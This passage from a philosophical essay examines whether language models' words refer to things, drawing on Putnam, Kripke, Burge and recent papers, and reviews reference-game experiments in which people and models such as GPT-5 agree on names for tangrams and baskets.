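If all three are true, a model trained only on text can't learn meaning. Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where E contains a language's expressions and I contains communicative intents, the things people use those expressions to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering the right intent from it. When A writes "coconut", she means to say something about coconuts, but the octopus receives only the word.

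Conceptual-role theorists dispute the first premise. Later work on reference mostly disputes the second, arguing that the words in a model's training text have a history that already connects them to things.

Today's models would give much better advice about the bear than GPT-2 did, partly because people have written so much about bears. An octopus that had read only one couple's messages would have far less information. But good advice about sticks doesn't show whether the word "sticks" in it refers to sticks. People often refer to things they know almost nothing about, so competence and reference don't always go together.

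### How people refer to things they have never met

In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Putnam wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concept of one was exactly the same as his concept of the other. Even so, his word "elm" referred to elms, so he would have been wrong if he had pointed at an elm and called it a beech.

He explained this by what he called the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings, but only a few can test whether a ring is gold, and the rest rely on them. Some words are therefore more like a steamship, which needs a crew, than a hammer, which one person can use.

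Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 an Englishman and his double on Twin Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts and feelings when they said "water", and no chemist on either planet could have told the liquids apart. Putnam held that the Englishman was nevertheless talking about H₂O and his double about XYZ.

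Tyler Burge described a man with arthritis in his ankles who comes to believe that he also has it in his thigh. His doctor says this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. He evidently had a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about an ailment he had defined for himself. Burge then imagined the same man in a community that used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge argued that the man's word and thought would then have been about something else. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, argues that the example shows much less than its supporters claim. But judging a model's words requires only Burge's claim about the man's word.

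Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is the false one that he invented the atomic bomb can still refer to Einstein. On his account, somebody first names a person or thing, and other people then pick up the name from one another in a chain. Kripke added that people who pick up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, a condition that has become central to the debate about models. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition, so he starts a new chain.

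### Luke, Peano and the model

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply these ideas to language models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine a student, Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He then texts a friend that Peano proved this, when in fact Kurt Gödel did. Luke has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel, so his beliefs can't be what connects his word to Peano. He refers to Peano because he has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't have said anything about anybody.

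Suppose a model trains on the same article and then writes the same false sentence. It has never met Peano and can't tell him from Gödel, but the same is true of Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that whether the model refers to Peano depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses the name. They don't claim to settle whether it belongs, but they think the way chatbots converse is some reason to say yes. They also imagine a man called Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to hold a conversation and wrote about Peano, most people would accept that he meant Peano.

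The Izzy example is a good argument that reference doesn't require senses. It is less useful for deciding whether a model belongs to the community, because Izzy is a human being who wants to get out, and we naturally attribute intentions to him that we might not attribute to a network.

Bender and Koller argue that a model can't *learn* how words relate to things. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that they are asking a different question, which is whether the model's words *have* that relation. The words could have it even if the model can't learn it. For example, the octopus's word "coconut" might refer to coconuts even though the octopus wouldn't recognise one.

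Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history can't explain what it refers to. The history of "water" explains why the word refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since nobody on Earth has come across XYZ. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because oxygen was also present every time people used the word for water. Ostertag considers whether everyone else might defer to chemists, who would never call pure oxygen "water". But chemists use the word differently between experiments, so someone still has to determine which of their uses counts.

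This is a good objection to history as a complete explanation of how "water" came to refer to water. But a model would only have to inherit a reference that people had already settled, however they settled it. Ostertag follows Kripke in holding that inheriting a reference requires an intention at every link in the chain. Ostertag accepts that if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't need them, nothing in principle prevents models' words from referring.

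In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) reply to Mandelkern and Linzen from an internalist position, which locates a word's meaning in the mind of its user rather than in the word's history. For an internalist, tracing a name's history back to Peano would not show what the name means.

### Whether someone has to intend the reference

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give the most direct argument against the view that a model's words refer to things. They argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models don't have those intentions.

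Their main evidence for the first premise comes from ambiguity. Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they assume she means the cricket bat. Most of us would still judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. Her intention determines what she said, even though the other reading would make her sentence true and is the one her audience assumes.

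Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses," "she" and "her" could each refer to either woman, which gives four readings. If Sita needs glasses to see far, it is natural to suppose that she was wearing them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that only the speaker's intention can make one of the four readings correct. They extend the argument to every word. Any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker has to connect it with the conventions of one. Someone who says "There is something in the boot" may be talking about footwear or a car, depending on whether they are speaking Canadian or British English.

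The examples are convincing, but they don't support a conclusion as strong as "meaningless". If Sita had no intention, "bat" might be ambiguous between an animal and a piece of sports equipment, but "window" would not be ambiguous in that way. The case for "meaningless" then depends on the argument from possible languages. There may well be a possible language in which "window" means cheese, but a model trained on English produces the word because English speakers have used it for windows. It isn't obvious that anyone has to rule out the other language each time the word is used.

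Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, borrows a related distinction from the philosopher Emma Borg. People's intentions may have been necessary to set up a convention without being necessary each time someone follows it. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives the example of an official who says "I hereby sentence you", whose words get their force from the office and not from what is in the official's mind. In another of Leighton's examples, someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" on paper, and a passer-by reads it and acts on it.

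Hattiangadi and Schoubye also allow some exceptions. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful, although the photocopier intends nothing, because it preserves what Carson meant. If a chatbot reproduces a paragraph of the book word for word, its output should presumably be meaningful too. They can fairly reply that most of what chatbots write isn't a copy of anything.

The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* describes automated messages that refer to a particular person although nobody sending them has that person in mind. The author and his son are both called Samuel and share an e-mail account. Their bank sends automated messages to "SAMUEL", and each message refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank is thinking of either man. But the author did mean himself by the name when he filled in a form at the start of the process. So reference may need an intention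 somewhere in a word's history without needing one in whatever produces the word today.

The first premise is therefore plausible for ambiguous words but doubtful as a general rule. Kripke's aardvark example does show that something has to distinguish continuing to use an old name from introducing a new one. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that this could be just an implicit tendency, like a small child's, to use words as one's community does. Whether a model could have such a tendency depends on the second premise.

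### Whether models lack the intentions

On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if she has separate internal representations for the two kinds of bat and the one for the animal explains why she spoke. A speaker doesn't have to think consciously about conventions. They think no language model meets this standard, but it is modest enough for researchers to test.

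One of their reasons is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or cricket. That is true only of the starting vector. As Grindrod explains, a transformer replaces each word's starting vector with new ones that depend on the surrounding words. It computes them using a weighted sum, in which the weights depend on how relevant each neighbouring word is.

A toy version needs only two numbers per vector, one for how strongly a word goes with animals and one for how strongly it goes with sport. Let "bat" start as (0.5, 0.5), "cave" as (1, 0) and "wicket" as (0, 1). If the new vector for "bat" takes 40 per cent from "bat" and 60 per cent from "cave", it becomes

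0.4 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.8, 0.2)

With "wicket" in place of "cave", it becomes (0.2, 0.8). Real models use far longer vectors, transform them before adding them up and repeat the process through many layers, but this simplified example shows how one starting vector can lead to two different internal states. The same reply applies to their worry that a model with one vector for the name "Muhammad" might refer to the famous boxer while telling some other Muhammad his credit score.

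Their other reasons are not much stronger:

- They point out that models work with fragments of text that often don't match whole words. But a network can combine fragments in its later layers, much as a reader combines letters.
- They argue that the same type of network can train on proteins or brain scans, so it can't know that its vectors stand for language. This is true of the design, but a network that has trained on English is a different thing from one that has trained on proteins.
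- They argue that training to predict text can produce only beliefs about text. Othello-GPT trained only to predict moves, yet it came to use an internal board.
- They contrast Sita's choice of words with the random element in a model's choice of the next piece of text. Developers can turn this off, and the model then always picks the most probable piece.

Evidence from inside models bears on the premise more directly. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, it had an internal state for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", before it began the second line. When they suppressed that state, the model ended the line with a different word. So an internal state helped determine what the model later wrote, which is part of what an implicit intention does. But the plan was for the *word* "rabbit", and a poet can plan to end a line with that word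 without having any rabbit in mind.

The preeclampsia experiment on the same model comes closer to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for, because an internal state for the disease explained the model's next question. Researchers could test "bat" similarly by finding the internal difference between its two senses, switching it mid-sentence and checking whether the model's topic changed to match, such as from wings to innings. If it did, the model would have something very like Sita's two representations, and one of them would explain what it wrote.

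Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that the experiment would only separate one pattern of text from another, because vectors, like marks on paper, can be interpreted in endless ways. This is again the vector grounding problem, which Coelho Mollo and Millière think a state's causes and history of selection can solve. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore can't just assume it has no solution.

Deference needs a different test. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a woman who learns about Peano from a web page and later names her aardvark "Peano" must acquire a second concept for the aardvark. So one could tell a chatbot that a user's aardvark is called Napoleon, then ask what Napoleon eats and where Napoleon lost his last battle. Sensible answers to both questions would show that it can keep the old use of the name apart from the new one. To meet the standard in full, researchers would also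 have to find two internal states behind the answers. Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge that someone could still insist that intending anything requires consciousness. The premise would then depend on whether models have experience, and tests of how they use names wouldn't help settle that.

The second premise is therefore unproven, and the most specific argument for it, the one about a single vector, is wrong about current models. But no experiment has yet shown that a model has a complete referential intention of the kind the argument requires.

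### Reference without a speaker's mind

Grindrod thinks people have been applying the wrong type of theory to language models, one that explains how a thought comes to be about something rather than how a word does. He doubts that the models meet the conditions for thoughts, but argues that their words can still be meaningful, because a word's meaning relies on a system that already exists.

He develops this with an idea from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished producers of a name from its consumers. Aristotle's friends were producers because they could recognise him, and what they learned from meeting him became part of what people associated with the name. Everyone alive today is only a consumer, relying on information that others have passed down, but we still refer to Aristotle when we use his name. Grindrod classes language models as consumers of every name they use. He thereby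 accepts part of Bender and Koller's complaint, because models depend on people to keep words connected to things.

However, Evans also required a speaker to intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to deal with names that several people share. Grindrod drops this requirement and needs a substitute. One candidate is Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can settle what a word referred to. On that view, a chatbot's "bat" could refer to the animal partly because its next sentence is about wings. The proposal has trouble with Sita's case, because her audience might go on talking about cricket. Grindrod suggests that intentions may be one route to meaning among several, and that models take another.

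He also considers Ruth Millikan's theory, which explains a word's meaning by what has kept people reproducing it. A word survives because speakers and hearers both benefit from its having a certain effect, which is its function. If that function helps explain why a model produced the word on a given occasion, the model's use belongs to the same line of descent as people's uses of it. The function plays no part in explaining the ants' trail, and hardly any in explaining the output of a program that chooses each word based only on the previous one.

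*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that the missing intention comes from the people who build the model. It rejects Steffen Koch's view that models inherit reference through chains like Kripke's, because training uses people's posts only as data about sequences of words. Someone could likewise count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books are about. The essay supports this claim about training partly with ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is poor evidence. It then compares ChatGPT to a thermostat that displays "70.3 F". The thermostat has no intentions either, but its display is true or false because someone designed it to report the temperature. Similarly, the essay argues, ChatGPT's designers intended it to give true and relevant answers, so its answers can be true or false.

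That explains how a chatbot's sentences can be about anything, but not which Muhammad a sentence is about. The designers had no particular Muhammad in mind, though the user may have. Leighton notes that when someone asks a model to draft an e-mail, the user's communicative aims can carry over to the text. If neither designer nor user determines which Muhammad is meant, someone who relies on derived reference has to appeal to the word's history or its context.

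Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, doubts that reference is a single link that a word either has or lacks. Rhee proposes that an expression has a referential profile, made up of the descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction that let people pick out the same thing. We can't inspect another person's thoughts about Paris, so we judge whether they mean Paris by whether they can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answer questions about it, accept corrections and return to it later in the conversation. A model has some of this profile, all of it derived from language, but lacks the parts that come from perception and memory of events.

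This is a useful way to describe how well a system handles a name, but it can't replace the historical account. Luke's profile for Peano is almost empty, and the one specific thing in it is true of Gödel. If the best-fitting profile determined the reference, Luke would be talking about Gödel, which is the mistake Kripke exposed with his examples. Rhee accepts that a chain of use may keep a word connected to its referent, and uses profiles mainly to explain how a system selects and uses what it has learned. On this view, a name can have a definite referent whether its profile is rich or poor.

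### Checking a single word

Suppose someone breaks an old thermometer and asks a text-only chatbot what to do. It replies, "Don't vacuum up the mercury." An assessor who wants to know whether "mercury" refers to the metal can proceed as follows.

1. **Trace the source.** The word in the model's training text goes back, through safety leaflets and chemistry books, to people who handled the metal. If the chatbot had instead recommended a book that doesn't exist, there would be no book at the end of the chain, and the title would refer to nothing however plausible it looked.
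2. **Check for ambiguity.** "Mercury" is also a planet and a Roman god. The thermometer settles the matter for any reader. To find out whether it also does so inside the model, researchers would have to look for separate internal states and test whether they affect the answer.
3. **Ask who would correct its use.** Chemists and poison specialists have the authority here. The assessor should check whether the chatbot gives way to good evidence from them and holds firm against a user who merely insists that mercury is a kind of syrup. Burge's patient deferred to a doctor, and he wouldn't have shown the same deference by agreeing with everyone.
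4. **State the verdict under each theory.** The verdicts below assume that the first three checks went well.

| Theory | What decides the matter | Verdict on "mercury" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bender and Koller | Whether the system could learn from its data how words relate to things | The model hasn't learned what the word means, and the reader supplies the meaning |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Whether the model belongs to a community whose use of the word goes back to the metal | It refers if the model belongs, which they leave open |
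| Kripke's condition on borrowing | Whether the model also intends to keep the community's reference | Undecided |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Whether a concept of the metal explains the output | It doesn't refer |
| Grindrod, following Evans | Whether the model has stored the information that goes with the word | It refers, with the model as a consumer |
| Designers' intentions | Whether the designers meant the system to give true answers | It refers, in a derived way |
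| Rhee | How much of the word's profile the model has | It refers in a derived way, through a profile without perception |

The person with the broken thermometer can follow the advice whichever row is right. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from chatbots. They think readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the words. This pretence gives the output what they call an ersatz meaning, and it often leads to true beliefs. The theories differ more when something goes wrong. If a chatbot writes that a named chemist faked her results, she will want to say that the sentence is about her and false. Grindrod can agree, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that, strictly speaking, it is neither about her nor false.

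## Checking whether a model takes part in settling meaning with people

When the diner at lunch took "too hot" to mean spicy and passed the yoghurt, the speaker could correct her. After that, both knew which sense the speaker meant, and each knew that the other knew. Psychologists call this shared stock of assumptions common ground. Imai, İnan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground*, define it as everything that everyone in a conversation believes, knows the others believe, and uses as a basis for what they do next. If the diner had noticed her mistake and said nothing, she would have understood, but the speaker, not knowing this, might have kept explaining.

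Nobody can observe common ground directly, so psychologists study it by giving people objects that have no agreed name and recording what the people come to call them.

### How two people agree on an ice skater

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes the classic experiment. Two students sat on either side of a screen, each with a copy of the same 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, a black figure, made of seven simple shapes, that might look vaguely like a person or an animal. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. They could talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then changed the order and the pair started again, for six trials in all.

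On the first trial, one director said that a figure looked like "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second it was "the person ice skating that has two arms", and by the fourth it was "the ice skater". On the sixth the director said only those three words. Across all eight pairs, directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the last, and the pairs misplaced only 2 per cent of the cards.

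The matcher helps the director name the figures. When one director called a figure "the rabbit", the matcher answered with a drawn-out "Uh", and the director added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. The matcher said "Okay" only after hearing this. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that a speaker can't complete a reference alone, because both partners have to accept it before they move on.

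On the first trial, directors' descriptions got shorter from the first card to the last, by 4.6 words per card. On the sixth trial they shrank by only 0.4 words per card, although the number of remaining cards fell just as fast. Having fewer cards to choose from therefore does not fully explain why directors said less. By the sixth trial, the partners were relying on names they had already accepted. Krauss and Weinheimer had earlier found that people shortened their descriptions only if the listener could answer back.

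A name like "the ice skater" is a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two partners to see an object in a certain way. Another pair might call the same figure something else.

### Models listening in

Someone who overhears a conversation can learn the names its speakers use for things without helping to choose them. In a 1989 experiment by Schober and Clark, people who heard every word but couldn't speak placed about 80 per cent of the cards correctly in the first round and 90 per cent by the fourth. People who could speak while placing the cards got almost all of them right.

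In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven vision-language models as overhearers. They used recordings made in 2001 of ten pairs of students. The recordings were unpublished, so the models couldn't have trained on them. Each pair had matched pictures of ten dogs over four rounds and pictures of ten baskets over another four. A model received the transcript of a round and an image of 13 pictures, three of them decoys, and had to list the other ten in the director's order.

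The students had made no mistakes. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged between 46 and 77 per cent, depending on the round and on how much they had already overheard. None of the seven models improved consistently as it read more of the same pair's conversation, and telling two of them the right answers after each round made no significant difference. Part of the difficulty was following a long transcript, since GPT-4o scored 16 points higher on dogs when it received one description at a time. The study had no human overhearers for these recordings, so Schober and Clark's figures are only a rough comparison.

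### Models as partners

An overhearer can't interject at the right moment, so a game in which the model takes part is a fairer test. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had people and GPT-5 describe ten tangrams to each other. Each figure came up once in each of five blocks. After every turn, both partners saw the correct figure and they swapped roles. Nobody told the human players whether their partner was a person.

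| Pair | Accuracy, first and last block | Words per description, first and last block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people | 81% and 93% | 20 and 6 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% and about 70% | about 30 in the last |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% and 99% | 58 and 56 |

The two copies of GPT-5 evidently learned from their earlier exchanges, because they started badly and finished nearly perfectly. But they kept giving long geometrical descriptions. Pairs of people compared a figure to something, such as an ice skater, in 68 per cent of their descriptions, while the two copies of GPT-5 did so in 5 per cent.

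Jones and colleagues also measured how far a pair reused its words, by dividing the number of words that two successive descriptions share by the number of different words in both:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

By the last block, pairs of people scored 0.43, mixed pairs scored 0.30, and pairs of GPT-5 copies scored about twice as high as pairs of people. This doesn't mean that the copies agreed better, because the score measures how much wording is repeated. A director who shortens "ice skater with two arms" to "ice skater" has kept the name but scores only 0.4, since two of the five words are shared, while one who repeats the same 56 words every time scores 1.

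In a second experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages to people were then about as short as people's, and 59 per cent of its partners thought it was human. The mixed pairs were still less accurate than pairs of people and reused fewer words, so long messages can't fully explain why they did worse. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures in similar ways to begin with, as two copies of one model presumably do. If so, success between copies is weak evidence that a model can reach agreement with somebody who sees things differently.

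In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) kept each partner in one role, which shows where mixed pairs go wrong. Their 89 pairs matched 12 pictures of baskets over four rounds. Pairs of people improved from 80 per cent accuracy to over 90, while pairs of GPT-5.2 copies fell from 92 to 77. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85 per cent and dropped by about 15 points a round. The model kept introducing new words in later rounds and sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. Some people asked it clarifying questions at first and then seem to have given up.

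That collapse may have had more to do with memory than with common ground. GPT-5.2 could reread the earlier conversation but no longer see the earlier pictures. Several of the same researchers later ran the basket game with those pictures left in view, and two copies of GPT-5.2 stayed accurate through all five rounds. The researchers had also corrected their software, so the pictures may not be the only reason for the improvement, and they didn't repeat the games with people.

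### Shortening on request

That later experiment, reported in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), was designed mainly to compare two instructions. One asked the models to be informative but concise, and the other explicitly told them to shorten their descriptions from round to round. Under the first, pairs of GPT-5.2 used about 1,250 words a round and pairs of GPT-5.5 about 710, with only modest reductions over time. The second cut these totals by 63 and 76 per cent respectively. By the fifth round, GPT-5.5 needed fewer than three words per basket, such as "rect picnic", all reused from earlier rounds, and got 97.5 per cent right.

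The researchers conclude that GPT-5.5 was obeying an instruction rather than adapting to a partner, though they acknowledge that their two prompts also differed in other ways, such as the format of the answers. A more basic problem with treating brevity as the sign of common ground is that people shorten their descriptions partly because talking takes effort, and a model has no such reason to save words. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model both to succeed and to keep its messages short, and it did form short conventions that worked with human listeners.

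A better sign is whether a pair's words depend on that pair's own history. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tangram games played by 42 human pairs and 45 GPT-5 pairs. For comparison, it created artificial pairs by combining rounds from two different pairs that described the same target at a similar stage. Members of an artificial pair knew the task equally well but had never talked to each other. Among people, about one turn in five contained wording that real partners shared, and the odds of shared wording were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. For GPT-5, about 98 per cent of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs.

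This is good evidence that shared wording between models doesn't establish a pact. It is weaker evidence that they have no pacts, because GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's. Two 59-word descriptions will almost always share some words, so the measure could not show a difference. GPT-5's sessions also stopped early whenever it broke a rule, and the average target came up fewer than two times. Swapping a model's partner halfway through would be a more direct test. A director who has settled on "the ice skater" with one matcher should return to a fuller description with a new one. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) studied how human speakers judge what they already share with a new partner.

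Settling a meaning also requires each side to accept correction from the other. Zeng, Paige and colleagues describe an experiment by Poelitz and others in which GPT-4.1 worked on a puzzle with people. It sometimes failed to clarify when they asked, or to update its assumptions after they corrected it. People also adopted its expressions more often than it adopted theirs. A model can also fail by agreeing too much. Imai and colleagues had pairs of models work out which photographs both partners could see. GPT-4.1 often copied its partner's answers, which raised its score when both had the same correct answers. Human pairs gained almost nothing this way.

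One remedy is to write the agreements down. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham, 2026) proposes a listener that keeps separate lists of the names it has accepted, those still under negotiation and those it has ruled out. A person could inspect and correct these lists. The listener can't yet ask questions, and it picked the right tangram from a single description only 42 per cent of the time. Still, a record like this would let an assessor check whether what the system has recorded as agreed matches what its user thinks was agreed.

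Low accuracy is no longer a general problem when recent models play with copies of themselves. But even GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, didn't settle on short names without a direct instruction, and none of these studies shows a model and a person reaching agreement as well as two people do.

### Whether any experiment could settle the matter

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that even a perfect score in such games would not make a model a participant in settling meaning. On his account, three things are true of every exchange between a person and a language model:

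1. **Only people enforce correctness.** A person decides whether an answer is accurate or relevant, by standards that come from human practices.
2. **Only people are accountable.** If somebody acts on a wrong answer, the consequences fall on the people who relied on the model or deployed it.
3. **An output has standing only if people take it up.** An answer that nobody reads isn't a move in any conversation, and one that a person reads and rejects counts only as a rejected move.

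Fenoglio thinks better models won't change this, because what matters is a speaker's position among others who assess one another's claims, as in Brandom's scorekeeping. To hold that position, a speaker must be open to challenge and sanction, and bear the consequences when others stop crediting what it says. "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion," he writes. Similarly, reasoning well about the law isn't enough to make someone a judge.

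Fenoglio extends the argument to researchers who expect a richer internal model of the world to supply what language models lack. He calls a world model "a representation without a practice". Defenders of world models can point to designs such as JEPA, the family that includes Meta's V-JEPA 2, which discard details that don't matter for the task. Fenoglio replies that engineers set the task, so they have decided what matters, whereas people in a practice can dispute what should count as relevant.

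Fenoglio is right that a procedure doesn't supply its own standard, as the network that learned clock addition showed. But choosing a standard is different from determining whether something meets it. People can decide that a robot should carry soup without spilling it, but they don't decide whether it has misjudged the weight of the pan. Fenoglio could answer that a spill is only an event until somebody treats it as a failure. That may be true of failure, but the robot's estimate of the weight would still be wrong.

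It is also unclear what could count against the claim that only people enforce correctness. Suppose a school uses a model to mark essays, and the model lowers a student's grade for a faulty argument. The student has to improve the argument or appeal, so the model seems to have enforced a standard on a person. Fenoglio can say that the school gave the model this role and that a teacher can overrule it. But human examiners also work under a school's authority, and a senior examiner can overrule them. If marking counts as enforcement only when a person does it, Fenoglio has defined enforcement as something only people do. He says that the criterion excludes behavioural tests by design. An assessor can adopt it for that reason, but shouldn't report it as a discovery about models.

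The claim about accountability is much easier to check against evidence, though the evidence is about institutions rather than neural networks. Courts, contracts and insurance policies show who has to answer for a statement. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake, which fits Fenoglio's account, but a different law could produce a different result. Fenoglio denies only that a machine could reach the position he describes through its own abilities. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems that position.

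A law could let a hospital's model make statements about drug doses on its own account. The model would have to keep a public record of its claims, defend them when a doctor objects and withdraw them if it can't. It could also object to the doctor's claims, and the doctor would have to answer. A fund in the model's name would pay for any harm, and after enough mistakes the model would lose the right to make such statements. People would then no longer be the only ones to enforce correctness or answer for mistakes, at least formally. But losing a right may not be a real sanction for a model that may not care about it. Fines on companies are a poor precedent, because even if a company itself doesn't care about anything, it consists of people who do.

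The model's network is the same on the day before the law takes effect and the day after, and on both days it writes "The maximum dose is 4 grams." On Fenoglio's account, the change of position could turn this sentence from raw material for human judgement into a claim of the model's own. The sentence does seem to gain something, since doctors can now hold the model to it. But a nurse would have understood "4 grams" the same way on both days, so the law appears to change the authority of the sentence and not what the words mean. A strict follower of Brandom would deny that authority and meaning can be separated so neatly, because for Brandom a claim's meaning lies in what it commits people to. Even so, the sentence ruled out a dose of 5 grams on both days, and the law changed only who was responsible for it.

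The reference games would still matter under such a law, because a model's behaviour gives people reasons to grant or refuse it standing, even though behaviour may not confer standing itself. A model that can't keep to the name it agreed with a patient on Monday would be a very poor candidate for the position, just as someone ignorant of the law would be a poor choice for judge.

### When people pick up a model's words

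People may be adopting models' words whether or not models have any standing. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) gathers estimates of how much published text now passes through language models. Kobak and others estimate that at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts from 2024 did. Liang and others estimate that by late 2024 models had helped to write about 14 per cent of the text of United Nations press releases and up to 24 per cent of that of corporate ones.

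These figures show that models write some of what people read, and Yakura and others provide evidence that people then talk differently. They found that words typical of language models have become more common in unscripted speech since the release of ChatGPT. This rise could have other causes, but they also found that people adopted a chatbot's words after brief exposure to them. In other experiments, AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, and people who wrote with a model that favoured one side of a debate shifted their own views.

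Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that such feedback can alter a community's norms of meaning, a process they call recursive semantic normalization. A model generates a phrase from patterns in what people have written, and people or institutions select, reuse and keep it until it becomes part of the language that everyone else encounters. This can happen even if no developer trains another model on the result. They draw on Putnam and Burge to argue that if a word's meaning depends partly on how a community uses it, changing that use can change the meaning.

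Fenoglio could accept most of their argument, because it doesn't require models to mean anything or have any authority, and people still do the selecting. But his claim that outputs gain standing only through human uptake makes uptake sound like a considered judgement, and a person may pick up a word from a chatbot without noticing.

The evidence doesn't yet show that models change norms of meaning, since a word can become more common without changing its meaning. Liapis and Panagopoulos themselves distinguish regularities in how people use a word from norms, and want researchers to separate changes machines cause from changes that would have happened anyway. Burge's example of a patient who thought he had arthritis in his thigh suggests what to look for. Suppose chatbots began to call any lasting ache "arthritis", and patients, health leaflets and insurance forms followed. If doctors could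 still correct the patient, only usage would have changed. If people instead began to correct doctors who reserved the word for joints, the norm would have changed too, and the patient would be right.

Such a change would also make Kripke's standard, a common test of whether a model uses a word as the community does, less reliable. A model could pass because the community had copied its usage. To rule this out, an assessor needs a record of how people used the word before the model was introduced.

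## Checking whether machines settle meanings among themselves

Two copies of GPT-5 played a tangram game without any person taking part, and by the end they were picking the right figure 99 per cent of the time. If a hospital used dozens of software agents to manage its beds, the agents might likewise come to use a word such as "ready" in a way that no nurse had agreed to.

Jelinek and colleagues call the extreme case Synthetic Sociality. It would require machines that each sense their surroundings from their own standpoint. Two such machines would approach the same object from different positions and with different goals, compare their representations of it and find where these differ. They might then agree on an interpretation, or keep their differences if the task allowed it. Either way, they could keep using a term for the same object and coordinate their actions. Jelinek and colleagues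 hold that this would only imitate meaning.

Researchers can test whether agents keep using a term for the same object, but not whether this falls short of meaning, because the framework settles that by definition. On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, by contrast, machines that checked and corrected one another's use of a word might have their own standard of correctness.

### How a naming game works

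Most of the evidence comes from the naming game, a model of how a group can agree on a word with nobody in charge. In the standard version, software picks two agents at random, one to speak and one to listen. The speaker says a word it knows for some object, or invents one if it knows none. If the listener doesn't know the word, the listener adds it to its list. If the listener does know it, both agents forget every other word they had for the object.

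Here is a short game with three agents and one object.

| Turn | Move | A's words | B's words | C's words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A invents "dax" and says it to B | dax | dax | none |
| 2 | C invents "wug" and says it to A | dax, wug | dax | wug |
| 3 | B says "dax" to C | dax, wug | dax | wug, dax |
| 4 | A says "dax" to C, who knows it | dax | dax | dax |

If A had happened to say "wug" on the last turn, A and C would have kept "wug" while B kept "dax", and the game would have continued. The group almost always ends up with a single word, but chance decides which one.

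Researchers who use language models usually change the rules slightly. Both agents choose from a fixed list at the same time, gaining points if their choices match and losing points if they don't. Each agent's memory holds only its last few encounters.

### Populations of language models

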